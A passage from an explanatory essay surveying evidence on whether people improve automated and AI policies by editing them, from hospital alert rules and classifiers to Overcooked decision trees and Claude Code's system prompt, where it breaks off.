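Wright and colleagues then surveyed chief medical information officers, who are responsible for hospitals' clinical computer systems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Changes to codes or data fields contributed at 18 sites, and people accidentally switched rules on or off at 12. Users' reports revealed malfunctions at 24 sites, and system testing did so at nine. The researchers recruited through a mailing list, and people who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply,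 so we can't use the survey to estimate how common malfunctions are across all hospitals.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found similar patterns across organizations and record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine more cases, some with missing alerts and some with unnecessary ones. These researchers collected malfunctions but didn't count successful edits, so their cases don't show how often an edit introduces a fault. But three of the four faults at Brigham and Women's began outside the rules, so an overseer can't keep a policy safe just by editing it carefully.

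### Aircraft after an inspection

Maintenance can damage physical equipment too. Mechanics inspecting an aircraft take apart and reassemble many healthy parts, and they sometimes make a mistake. During the Second World War, the biologist C. H. Waddington found that British patrol bombers needed more repairs just after their scheduled 50-hour maintenance. *Sometimes less is better*, an article from the engineering society STLE, quotes Waddington's conclusion that the work was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs."

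*Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance* (Scarpazza and Hutter, 2025) measured the effect in small aircraft using US accident records from 2008 to 2024. In the first hour of flying after an inspection, the risk of an accident or serious incident caused by the aircraft alone was 33.8% above the baseline, and it stayed above it for about 31 hours. The records don't include uneventful flights, so the paper used accidents caused only by human error to estimate how much flying people do at each point after an inspection. If pilots are more careful just after an inspection, this method exaggerates the effect.

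Reading a policy is safer than inspecting an engine because the overseer doesn't have to take anything apart. The overseer risks introducing a fault only when they save an edit.

### Which causes apply to a policy nobody wrote?

People wrote the hospital's rules and the Linux code. When an algorithm produces the decision tree or program, some causes of bad corrections are worse because no person wrote the policy.

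Hidden dependencies affect both kinds of policy. The amiodarone rule depended on a code number that other people controlled, and the Pong program depended on the enemy following the ball. Learned policies may have more dependencies like the one in Pong, because a training algorithm will use any pattern that improves the score. Decision trees offer some protection, because replacing the action in one leaf changes the policy's choices only in situations that reach that leaf. But the new action can lead to situations that the old policy rarely met, where other branches determine the action. Moving a threshold near the top of the tree can affect every branch below it.

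People also lose track of why a rule exists. At Brigham and Women's, the documentation was incomplete, but an engineer could ask colleagues what a rule was for. Nobody can explain the purpose of a learned rule in this way. An odd branch might reflect noise in the data or prevent a rare accident. An overseer can look up the training examples that reach the branch, but these may not show which it is. The pneumonia model's records, for example, supported its dangerous asthma rule.

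Another possible cause is unfamiliarity with the code. Yin and colleagues found that developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. That number alone doesn't show that newcomers are worse at fixing bugs, because they may also have made 27% of the correct fixes. Still, unfamiliarity plausibly increases the risk, and everyone is unfamiliar with a policy that an algorithm has just produced. This matters more for large policies, since a newcomer can study all of a 16-leaf tree. The problem can also recur, because retraining may produce a different tree that the overseer has to learn.

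Time pressure and narrow attention are problems no matter who wrote the policy. *Incorrect bug fixes* notes that developers often work to tight deadlines and focus on the reported bug, while testers focus on showing that the fix works. Neither group looks much at the rest of the system. An overseer resolving a complaint is in the same position, whether they are editing a decision tree or a sentence in a system prompt.

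Faults that cause silence are also equally possible in written and learned policies, and they can do a lot of damage because they last so long. The lead alert was broken for about 45 times as long as the antiplatelet alert. A silent fault that lasts 45 times as long as an obvious one does about 11 times as much total harm, even if it does only a quarter as much per day. At roughly that ratio, a correction with a 7% chance of adding such a fault stops being worthwhile.

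An edit can also replace an obvious fault with one that nobody reports. After the thermostat edit, the ten employees stop complaining. If the night guard says nothing, the overseer may take the lack of complaints as proof that the edit worked.

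## Do people improve classifiers and recommenders by editing them?

Studies of software maintenance measure what happens when people change rules that other people wrote. A more direct test is to let people edit something an algorithm has learned and measure whether it improves. Most of these experiments use classifiers, which sort items into categories, or recommenders, which choose what to show a user. Both are easier to study than a policy that controls a robot or a building, because a wrong answer about one item usually has little effect on the next.

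Editing has had mixed results. It seemed to make a news recommender worse, and it left a text classifier about the same. In another experiment, it made decision trees better or worse depending on the test data. An edit seems to help when the editor knows something that the training data don't show, but editors in some of these experiments had little chance to have such knowledge.

### Editing a news profile

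*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested editable profiles on YourNews, a news site that learns users' interests from the articles they open. Each profile is a list of up to 100 weighted keywords, and the site ranks new articles by how closely their words match the list. In the editable version, the keywords appear beside the news, with the most important in the largest type. Users can remove a keyword with one click or type in a new one, and the ranking changes immediately.

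An earlier study by Waern found that editing improved poor profiles but usually harmed good ones. Users in that study had to wait to see the effects of their edits, so Ahn and colleagues expected people who saw the effects immediately to learn from their mistakes.

Ten graduate students played the part of analysts collecting news about school shootings and contaminated food. Each student used the version with an editable profile for one topic and a version with a hidden profile for the other. In the second of two sessions, over 90% of the top-ranked articles were relevant with the hidden profile, significantly more than with the editable one. Of the articles the students chose for their own collections, 75% were relevant with the editable profile, compared with 87% with the hidden one.

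The table shows what each student changed in the editable version and how many of the top 20 articles were relevant.

| Topic | Keywords added | Keywords removed | Relevant articles in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| School shootings | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| School shootings | 3 | 4 | 84% |
| School shootings | 1 | 15 | 30% |
| Contaminated food | 3 | 0 | 75% |
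| Contaminated food | 6 | 0 | 67% |
| Contaminated food | 4 | 5 | 61% |
| Contaminated food | 6 | 0 | 61% |
| Contaminated food | 1 | 4 | 52% |

Ahn and colleagues found some evidence that removing a keyword did about four times as much harm as adding one. They plotted each student's results against the number of edits and increased the weight on removals until a straight line fit the points best. Each line had only five points. For school shootings, one student made 15 of the 20 removals. Without that student, and with every edit counted equally, relevance drops about half as much per edit. For contaminated food, three of the five students removed nothing. The factor of four therefore depends on a few students and may not apply to others.

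Poor results may also have prompted the edits. When the student who removed 15 keywords began the second session, fewer than 40% of the top articles were relevant, and the totals don't show how many keywords the student had already removed. This student and the one with the lowest score for contaminated food both did well with the hidden profile, so they weren't simply bad at the task, although they were working on the other topic at the time.

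Many students complained that the site kept recommending stories they had already read, and Ahn and colleagues suspect that some edits were attempts to push these stories down. A student tired of the same story about contaminated spinach might remove "spinach," for example, and the site would then also rank new reports about spinach lower. The researchers still counted a repeated story as relevant, so a student who succeeded in getting rid of it would have lowered the score. But students using the editable version also covered fewer of the main events in their collections (60% compared with 75% for contaminated food, and 71% compared with 78% for school shootings), which suggests that at least some of the harm was real.

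A follow-up with 20 students, *NewsMe* (Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, 2007), had less clear results. *NewsMe* let people edit lists of articles they wanted to follow or avoid, instead of keywords. The recommendations were not significantly better or worse than those of a version without editing. Only four students changed their profiles in the second of three stages, and the two who made the most changes got the worst recommendations for their topics. But in the third stage, two students who had changed nothing got recommendations almost as bad as those of the heaviest editor on the same topic. Neither experiment gave any sign that editing improved the recommendations, but they can't show how much harm it did.

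### How fixing visible mistakes leads to overfitting

A model overfits when it matches accidental features of particular examples and then does worse on new ones. This can happen when an algorithm trains on too little data or when a person keeps adjusting a model to correct the mistakes they see on the screen.

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people who had studied or built machine learning models to each edit a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The classifier started with about 6,460 words and short phrases as inputs. The software presented 56 of the most informative words one at a time, with examples of their use and the classifier's score with and without each word. After the participant decided whether to keep a word, the software retrained the classifier. Choosing words is less direct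 than rewriting a rule, because the algorithm still determined how to use the remaining words.

Wu and colleagues divided the reviews into three sets:

- The algorithm trained on 400 reviews.
- Another 100 reviews, the development set, produced the scores that participants saw.
- A test set of 2,500 reviews measured the result. Neither the algorithm nor the participants used these while building the classifier.

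The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set. The fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23), so it doesn't prove that editing harmed the classifier. But the clear improvement participants saw disappeared on new reviews, and the researchers would have missed this without a separate test set.

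For example, suppose a classifier uses 20 useless words, and removing each one is equally likely to correct or spoil one review in a development set of 100. An editor who removes only the words whose removal raises the score will remove about ten and get about ten more reviews right. Each removal looks sensible, but the gains are due to chance, so on new reviews the same removals make no difference on average.

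Chance probably had a large effect in the real experiment too. Removing one word changed the displayed score by an average of 0.04 to 0.05. One word out of 6,460 is unlikely to matter that much, so most of the change may have come from retraining and the small number of reviews.

An overseer who edits a policy in response to complaints can make the same mistake. If a broken window made the office cold for a week in January, raising the thermostat's threshold to 22 degrees would have prevented that week's complaints. A test on those complaints would show only an improvement, even though the new threshold would make the office too warm in all the other weeks.

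The participants removed 28 words on average, but the displayed scores supported only about half of those removals. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues asked 100 crowdworkers to judge words for an imaginary classifier with invented scores. For instance, they told the crowdworkers that including "amazing" would reduce the score from 94 to 52. How strongly positive or negative a word sounded had about three times as much influence on their decisions as the score did, and the 25 practitioners gave the two factors similar weights. Perhaps people's knowledge of words didn't help because the classifier could already learn from 400 reviews that, for example, "awful" is a bad sign.

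Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with film reviews, tweets and emails. The simulated editors followed the scores, the meanings of the words, or a mixture of both, and none improved the classifiers on average. In one strategy, the editor took the most badly misclassified document and changed the inputs until the classifier got it right. The researchers expected this strategy to do worst, but its results did not differ significantly from the others'.

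The effect of editing depended on the amount of data. Editing helped slightly when the training and development sets totaled 500 examples, had no reliable effect with 1,000, and did harm with 5,000. Human knowledge is more useful when an algorithm has little data to learn from. But adding examples improved the classifiers more than editing did, so labeling more data may be a better use of people's time.

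The experiment with practitioners was narrow. People could only remove words, and the software chose words that were especially likely to be useful but didn't explain how the classifier used them. Perhaps most importantly, the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the data contained no general fault for a person to correct.

### Edits by people who know something the data don't show

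In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave participants different knowledge from the AI's. They split each of three datasets into two groups, dividing the income and heart disease data by sex and the house price data by the age of the house. They trained a neural network on one group and gave participants a decision tree based on the other as guidelines.

The 43 participants came from one university. Fifteen could read the AI's rules as a decision tree but couldn't change them. Another 14 wrote and edited the rules by hand, and the software converted their tree into an equivalent network. The remaining 14 could also have a tool called CoExplain improve their rules by adjusting the thresholds or rearranging the tree. The table shows the average accuracy of the final models.

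| Test data | Read-only rules | Manual editing | AI-assisted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group the AI trained on | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The group behind the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

Manual editing lowered accuracy by 19 points on the first group and raised it by 22 points on the second. Whether the edits improved the model therefore depends on the cases it will meet in use. If a fraction q of those cases resemble the group behind the guidelines, and the rest resemble the AI's training data, the expected accuracies in percent are:

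read-only rules: 78.9 − 29.4q

manual editing: 59.8 + 11.6q

AI-assisted editing: 69.9 + 5.8q

Manual editing beats the original model when q is above about 0.47, and AI-assisted editing does so when q is above about 0.26. The second threshold is lower because AI-assisted editing keeps more of what the AI learned from its own data. An overseer seldom knows q exactly, but can often judge whether the system will face cases that its training data left out or misrepresented.

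A held-out test can reveal overfitting, but it can also make a good edit look bad if the test data have the same fault as the training data. For example, the asthma correction made with GAM Changer would have looked slightly harmful in a test on the same hospitals' records.

Chen and colleagues' results don't show how often people's knowledge is better than the data. The researchers gave participants guidelines that suited the second test, so anyone who copied them into the model would do fairly well on it. Outside the laboratory, an expert's guidelines may be out of date or wrong. Participants in a preliminary study often preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

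The study was also small. The effects of editing varied across the three tasks, and the overall difference between the groups on the guideline data wasn't significant, although the average improvements were large. The 14 people who edited by hand appear to be the same 14 who took part in the preliminary study, even though the paper reports assigning participants to groups at random.

The editors did understand their models better. When Chen and colleagues hid the rules and asked participants to predict the AI's answers, people who had written or edited rules were right 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the task and tool. People who could only read them were right 60% to 67% of the time. Part of this difference probably came from the setup, because the readers had just learned guidelines that contradicted the AI's rules. Still, overseers are likely to find a rule they wrote easier to predict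 than one produced by an algorithm.

AI assistance cut the average editing time from about seven minutes to just over three. Participants accepted about 90% of the tool's suggested changes, which could mean the suggestions were good or people didn't question them enough. One participant accepted a completely reorganized tree because "I think the AI will just give me a better one."

Chen and colleagues also estimated the work needed to correct the heart disease model with new training data. The model needed 148 labeled examples, or about 16 minutes of labeling, to match the average result of AI-assisted editing. The researchers labeled the examples using the guideline tree, so the comparison assumes the guidelines are right. The editing time also excludes the time people spent learning the guidelines.

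### Explanations help, but satisfaction is a poor guide

People may correct a classifier better when they can see why it made a mistake. Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug to show people the words behind each decision and let them correct the answer or say which words should matter (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020, *No Explainability without Accountability*). Its users understood and corrected the classifier's mistakes better than people whose system had no explanations and didn't let them adjust the importance of words.

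This is some of the best evidence for editing. It also suggests one reason the film review experiment found no benefit, since those participants saw scores and examples but no explanation of the classifier's decisions. Wu and colleagues note that EluciDebug's accuracy generally rose as people gave it more feedback, but that adjusting words didn't always produce the most accurate classifier. They also criticize the system for having no separate development set, because its users could overfit to the test data unnoticed.

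Smith-Renner and colleagues studied how people feel about correcting a classifier. In two experiments with 180 people each, participants saw a classifier sort emails by whether they were about hockey or baseball. It was about 76% accurate in the first experiment and 95% in the second. Some participants could correct its answers or name the words it should use, while others could only watch. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the classifier would use it later, but the classifier never did.

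With the weaker classifier, people who could give feedback were less frustrated and more willing to trust and use the system, although their feedback had changed nothing. At least 93% of every group in that experiment thought it was important to be able to give feedback. People were especially unhappy when they were given explanations but couldn't respond to them. These findings are good reasons to offer people some control, but they also mean that an overseer can feel better about a system after an edit that achieved nothing. The students using YourNews tended to rate the editable version more highly, even though its recommendations were worse.

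### Treating an edit as evidence

In the film review experiment, the software completely removed any word a participant rejected, even if the decision was doubtful. Wu and colleagues suggest treating people's input as uncertain evidence instead. The software would then combine each edit with the training data, so that a bad edit does less damage.

Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, did this by letting people point out words and phrases that are typical of a topic. To classify a new message, their algorithm fits a small model to the training messages and gives those most similar to the new one the most influence. If d is the distance between a training message and the new message, its weight is:

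w = exp(−d² / k²)

A larger k lets more distant messages contribute. People's suggestions change the distance, d. For example, if someone marks "space shuttle" as typical of messages about outer space, a new message containing that phrase moves closer to the training messages on that topic. Those messages gain influence, but the algorithm still uses all the words in the training messages to decide. A misleading suggestion shifts the weights without forcing a particular answer.

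Das and colleagues tested whether 43 people with no background in machine learning could improve text classifiers by suggesting useful words and phrases. Participants had up to 12 minutes to read 24 messages about computers, items for sale, medicine and outer space, and they marked 32 words or phrases on average. Their suggestions significantly improved all of the main algorithms the researchers compared, but some scores were up to about 10 points lower than with ideal suggestions, which the researchers generated by analyzing the whole collection. When the researchers ignored new phrases people had invented, two of the three algorithms still improved significantly and the third did not. Wu and colleagues point out that some of the algorithms that also learned from unlabeled messages did worse than algorithms that ignored people's suggestions.

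The ideal suggestions may not have been better in every respect. The most informative word for medicine was "writes," which no participant chose. It has nothing to do with medicine, and was probably informative because people often use it to introduce a quotation when replying to a message. A classifier that relied on it would do well on this collection but could fail on medical messages from elsewhere. The participants' choices were less informative on average but more closely related to the topics.

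When people see what the machine has learned before they give their opinion, their answers repeat some of the information in the training data. If the software treats those answers as independent evidence, it counts that information twice and becomes too confident.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, worked out a correction for this. Their model predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in 500 reviews. It showed people its estimate of the probability that a word was useful, and they could move a slider to give their own. The correction assumes that people combine the machine's estimate with their own knowledge in a rational way. If the machine's probability is m and the person's answer is u, the new evidence from the person is the ratio between the two odds:

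new evidence = [u / (1 − u)] ÷ [m / (1 − m)]

For "best," the machine's estimate was 0.89 and people's average answer was 0.90. The odds ratio is about 1.1, so people's answers added almost no information. If the software had treated 0.90 as independent evidence, its estimate for this word would have risen to nearly 0.99. For "recommend," the machine's estimate was only 0.16, but people's average answer was 0.74. The odds ratio is about 15, which is strong evidence that the machine had missed something.

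Of the 45 people whose answers the researchers analyzed, 22 saw the machine's estimates. Their uncorrected answers reduced the average squared error on new reviews from 1.835 to 1.744. The correction reduced it to 1.705 and improved the predictions for all 22 people. The total reduction was only about 7%, but it shows that people's knowledge can improve a text model even when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

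This result differs from that of the film review experiment, perhaps partly because people gave their input differently. Daee and colleagues' participants could express degrees of confidence instead of deleting words. They also answered only once and never saw how their answers affected the model's score, so they couldn't adjust their answers in response to chance improvements. The two studies also used different tasks and models, though, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

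A system that weighs a person's edit against the data may also overrule it. CoExplain does this when it improves a tree, by looking for a model with a low value of:

L = L_data + λ_b · L_behavior + λ_t · L_topology

The first term measures mistakes on the training data. The second measures disagreement with the answers the user's rules would give, and the third measures changes to the structure of the user's tree. Users control λ_b and λ_t with sliders. At high settings, the tool stays close to what the user wrote, and at low settings it mostly follows the data. One participant objected when the tool dropped bedrooms and bathrooms from the rules for house prices. Users can also lock a threshold so that the tool can't move it while adjusting the others.

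The asthma correction needs this kind of lock, because a system that weighed it against the hospital records might partly restore the old pattern. An opinion about whether "recommend" predicts a good review doesn't need one, because more reviews can show whether it is right. Before making an edit, an overseer therefore needs to decide whether the available data could show that the edit is wrong. If so, the system should weigh the edit against the data.

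## Do people improve an agent's policy by rewriting it?

An agent affects which situations it meets later, unlike the classifiers that participants edited in Chen and colleagues' study. Editing one part of an agent's policy can therefore cause problems in another.

Suppose the office staff still find the mornings chilly, so the overseer changes the 20 in the thermostat's heating line to 24. The building is now at 24 degrees when people arrive. Ten people and their computers warm it past 25 by mid-morning, and the next line of the program turns on the air conditioning, which used to run only in summer. The edit would pass a test of the morning temperature, but the system now heats and cools the building on the same January day.

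Small risks add up over the steps of a task. If an edited agent has a 1% chance at each step of entering a situation that its other rules handle badly, it has about an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 steps.

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. A human player began by putting an ingredient on the counter for the AI to pick up. The AI, a neural network that had learned to work on its own, froze for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored nothing.

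Testing an edited policy therefore requires running the whole task. Ringer and Tokio's pruning method does this after every change and records each accepted change with its measured effects.

### The Overcooked experiment

Paleja and colleagues tested whether people could improve an AI cook by editing its decision tree. Their 50 participants were 18 to 32 years old, and most were engineering students. Each game lasted 200 steps, and both cooks shared the score. The researchers made the cooks move at the same time so the AI couldn't score points through speed alone.

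In the first of two kitchens, Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass things to each other. In the second, Optional Collaboration, each cook can work alone, but sharing ingredients makes it easier to produce soups that mix onions and tomatoes. Those soups earn 50 points, while soups with one ingredient earn 30.

The tree's inputs are 13 yes-or-no facts about the pots, the counters and what the cooks are holding. Each leaf gives probabilities for whole tasks, such as fetching an onion, and a route planner works out the individual steps. The researchers trained the tree by trial and reward rather than by having it imitate a neural network. They started with 256 leaves because larger trees learned better.

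An algorithm then removed branches that the agent could never reach, which doesn't change the agent's behavior. For example, if the tree has already checked whether a pot is full, a second check further down has only one possible answer, so the algorithm can remove the other branch. Pruning left two leaves in Forced Coordination and three in Optional Collaboration, so the agent in Forced Coordination chose its tasks with a single yes-or-no check.

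Editors could add or remove branching points, change which fact each one tests, and change the actions in a leaf or their probabilities. They had no time limit and could build a tree with up to 16 leaves. Anyone who used all 16 would be writing most of the policy, so the experiment tested people's ability to write rules as well as correct them.

The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each of five groups:

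| Group | AI partner | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | Tree | People changed the tree and viewed the result |
| Retraining | Tree | The AI trained for five minutes using recent play, and people viewed the tree |
| Viewers | Tree | People viewed the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden tree | Tree | People took a break without seeing the tree |
| Network | Neural network | People took a break without seeing the policy |

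Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen and tried to get the highest possible score in the last one.

### Editing helped in one kitchen

In Optional Collaboration, the editors scored significantly higher in the last round than the viewers, who had started with the same tree. The editors also improved significantly between the first and last rounds, but so did the retraining group, and the two groups' scores in the last round weren't significantly different. The experiment doesn't show that a person's edits were better than five minutes of automatic training.

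In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly. The editors' average score fell after the first round and recovered in the last. Paleja and colleagues compare this to human teams, which often do worse while their members get used to each other. A simpler explanation is that some early edits made the AI worse and later ones repaired the damage. Ten editors are too few to tell which explanation is right, and their results varied widely. In the third and fourth rounds, several editors scored higher than anyone in the network group.

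Seeing the tree without being able to change it brought no measurable benefit in either kitchen. This may be partly because a tree with two or three leaves doesn't contain much information.

People who were familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration, while video game experience made no significant difference. The analysis seems to combine all five groups, so we can't tell whether familiarity with trees made people better editors. Usability scores for the editing interface varied widely, from below 35 to above 75, with an average of 58 and a standard deviation of 28.

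### How much did the weak starting policy matter?

The network group generally did best. In Forced Coordination, its best scores were significantly higher than those of all four groups with trees. In Optional Collaboration, it beat every group except the editors by a significant margin. But the network was already better than the trees before anyone played, as the average scores with artificial partners show:

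| Kitchen | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 |

The network scored 28% higher than the tree in Forced Coordination and 72% higher in Optional Collaboration. Comparing the editors with the network group therefore mixes the effect of editing with the effect of a worse starting policy. The editors and the viewers began with the same tree, so comparing them gives a better estimate of the effect of editing. In that comparison, editing helped in Optional Collaboration and made no significant difference in Forced Coordination.

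An organization choosing between the two kinds of policy would still care about the comparison with the network, because it may have to accept a weaker policy to get one that people can edit. In Forced Coordination, the ability to edit didn't make up for the tree's weaker start. In Optional Collaboration, it's unclear whether it did, because a study with groups of ten could easily miss a real difference. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had stopped training the network when its performance matched the tree's.

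Paleja and colleagues also wrote two simple strategies for Optional Collaboration and tested each with a pair of programs. The programs scored 306 when each cook worked alone and 408 when they shared ingredients. None of the groups with human players came near 408. The comparison isn't exact, because both cooks were programs and the sharing strategy might not fit in a 16-leaf tree. But it shows that much better teamwork was possible, and the editors didn't achieve it in three rounds of changes.

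### Bad policies are easier to improve

Editing helped more in the kitchen where the tree was further behind the network. Other experiments suggest that people can improve an agent's policy when it starts out poor.

In the 2021 paper *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, people with a basic understanding of programming edited learned programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves markers around a grid. The average reward rose by 97% with three edits and by 125% with five. However, the researchers chose three tasks on which the programs did badly, and the acknowledgments list only three participants.

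The edited programs were probably worse than usual, too. The learning method's average scores on the three tasks were 0.81, 0.45 and 0.45 out of 1. Raising all three to 1 would be an average improvement of 89%, so an improvement of 125% is possible only if the programs people received scored lower than these averages. The experiment shows that people can repair a bad program, but it doesn't show what would happen if they edited a good one.

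In a newer and larger study, *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), 34 participants taught an agent to drive a simulated racing car. Most had little or no experience of developing AI. Half could only demonstrate, and an ordinary neural network learned to copy their driving. The others could also give written instructions, such as to slow down before turns. A language model turned the instructions into a small program, and an algorithm set the program's numbers to match the demonstrations.

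The participants didn't edit the code themselves, but some wrote instructions that were close to code. In one case, the system described a policy using a measurement called "border," which indicates a sharp corner. The participant then told it to accelerate when "border<0.4," and the language model put that exact condition into the program.

Both groups' agents averaged speeds of around 50 on the training track. The agents given instructions were 8 to 11 points faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and with random disturbances to the controls. They also needed 44% less demonstration data and improved as people taught them over several rounds.

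The groups differed in their kind of policy as well as in how people taught it, so Zhu and colleagues also had the language model write a program without anyone's instructions and trained it on the same demonstrations. This program did worse than the ones written with people's instructions, which suggests that the instructions were useful. But people who gave instructions weren't significantly more optimistic about how their agents would do on new tracks than people who didn't, so they seem not to have realized how much better their agents would do.

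### Letting software choose the numbers

People often know what an agent should have done without knowing which number to change. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) describes a way for them to correct a robot without knowing this. The robots have several modes, such as approaching a ball and kicking it, and rules for switching between them. A person marks a moment in a recording when the robot was in the wrong mode and gives the right one. Software then works out how to change the numbers in the rules.

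In their example, a soccer robot reaches the ball but doesn't kick it. The ball is 40 units to one side, and the rule allows a kick only if this distance is less than half of a setting called maxDist. The setting is 80, and 40 is not less than 40. The software fills in the recorded measurements and looks for a change, δ, that makes the condition true:

40 < 0.5 × (80 + δ)

It raises maxDist to 80.5. When there are several corrections and several settings, the software minimizes:

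cost = H × (number of corrections not satisfied) + Σⱼ |δⱼ|

A larger H makes the software satisfy more of the corrections, even if that moves the settings further from their original values.

Holtz and colleagues compared this method with an expert who had 30 minutes to adjust the settings by hand, with full access to the code and a simulator. A follow-up, *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020), added a car that overtakes slower traffic. The table shows how often each robot succeeded in thousands of simulated trials.

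| Task | Corrections | Original settings | Expert | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Deflecting a ball | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docking with a charger | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overtaking traffic | 2 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The method also raised a real soccer robot's success rate from about 25% to 73% after three corrections, and to about 85% after two more. A more complicated program that the team had tuned extensively for a competition succeeded about 75% of the time, although it included features for situations that didn't come up in these trials.

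The results are impressive for so little human input, but the original settings were poor, and half an hour of one expert's time is a weak baseline. The method also assumes the program has the right structure and only the numbers are wrong. For example, it could adjust the thermostat's thresholds, but it couldn't add the missing test for whether someone is in the building at night.

Corrections can also have side effects. In one of the 2020 experiments, the robot sometimes kicked too early, and its success rate was 78.5%. A correction to make it wait helped in some parts of the field and hurt in others, leaving the rate at 78.3%. The correction described only the fault, so it gave the software no information about which kicks to preserve. The researchers then added 20 examples of successful kicks to preserve, and the rate rose to 82.6%.

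### Did the edits make the agents safer?

None of these experiments, including the test of the Seaquest edit, counted unsafe actions before and after people edited a policy. The Overcooked score counts soups, the Karel score counts completed tasks, and the driving study measured speed. Zhu and colleagues excluded one participant whose agent was slower than a car that only steers left. Excluding an outlier is reasonable when comparing averages, but an overseer would want to know how often teaching goes that badly.

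The overtaking task is closer to a safety test, because the car succeeds only if it passes the slower traffic without getting too close to any other vehicle. But a low success rate could mean either that the car drove dangerously or that it failed to overtake.

In *Can You Improve My Code?* (Abdollahi, Ameen and colleagues, 2023), fifteen people, most of them students, wrote programs to drive a simulated car on a highway. On average, their best programs crashed in 19 of 25 drives. One participant apparently wanted the car to slow down when another car was in the same lane, but the program checked whether two positions were equal and also more than 200 apart. That is impossible, so the car never slowed down.

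Software then tried replacing each program's lines one at a time and kept changes that raised the game score, which rewards avoiding collisions. The average number of crashes fell to about three in 25 drives. This shows that editing can make an agent much safer when the score includes safety, but the edits here were made by software to programs that people had written.

The results also show why researchers should count crashes separately from the score. One participant's original program scored 35.71 and crashed twice in 25 drives. Another participant's program scored 35.72 after the software edited it, but crashed 4.7 times on average. The game also gives points for speed and for staying in the right-hand lane, so a car can crash more often and still score as well. To test human edits with the same game, researchers could ask people to correct a faulty driving program and count the crashes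 before and after.

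## What happens when the editable policy is written in plain language?

The people in these experiments edited trees, small programs and numbers, but most people who edit an AI policy today do it by changing sentences. Companies use system prompts to set a chatbot's tone, the length of its answers and what it refuses. Programmers write similar instructions for coding agents, which are language models that can read and change files and run commands. The agent loads these instructions at the start of each session from a file usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 60,000 open-source projects that have such a file. Online platforms can also have a model judge each post against a written moderation policy, such as a page that defines harassment.

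A building manager who can't program could write a policy like this for the office:

*Keep the building comfortable for anyone inside, and have it warm when the staff arrive.*

A good language model would probably heat the building for the night guard, even if the manager never thought about guards. The thermostat program couldn't do this, because it heats only when a written condition holds. But anyone can trace what the program does at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, and the manager can't do that with the sentence. The model's action depends on its weights as well as the text:

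action ~ P_θ(action | text, situation)

P_θ is the probability the model gives each possible action, and θ stands for the model's weights, which stay the same when someone edits the text. To learn what an edit does, someone has to run the model, usually more than once, because it may act differently each time.

The text doesn't bind the model either. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, receives CLAUDE.md as context, not as enforced configuration. For anything that must hold, the handbook recommends a permission rule, which software enforces. Claude Code also loses some instructions when it condenses a long session. It rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file, but not instructions the user typed only into the conversation.

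### Two length limits in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic edited Claude Code's system prompt and made the agent worse at coding. The company was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote much more than its predecessor. To shorten the output, the team told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. A tool call is an action such as opening a file or running a test.

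According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions, and the limits went live with the new model on April 16. Users had already been complaining about two other faults, a lower default for how long the model reasons and a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. While investigating, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each one with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

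These instructions were unambiguous. A careful reader might have suspected that they would hurt performance, since Anthropic says that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems. But the reader couldn't have told from the text how much performance would drop, or whether older models would be affected too.

A drop this small is also hard to detect by testing. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks before an edit and 57% afterwards. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about this many independent runs of each version:

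n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,200

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. But more runs wouldn't have helped if Anthropic's original evaluations didn't include the kind of task that the limits made harder.

The removal tests that found the drop are simple in principle:

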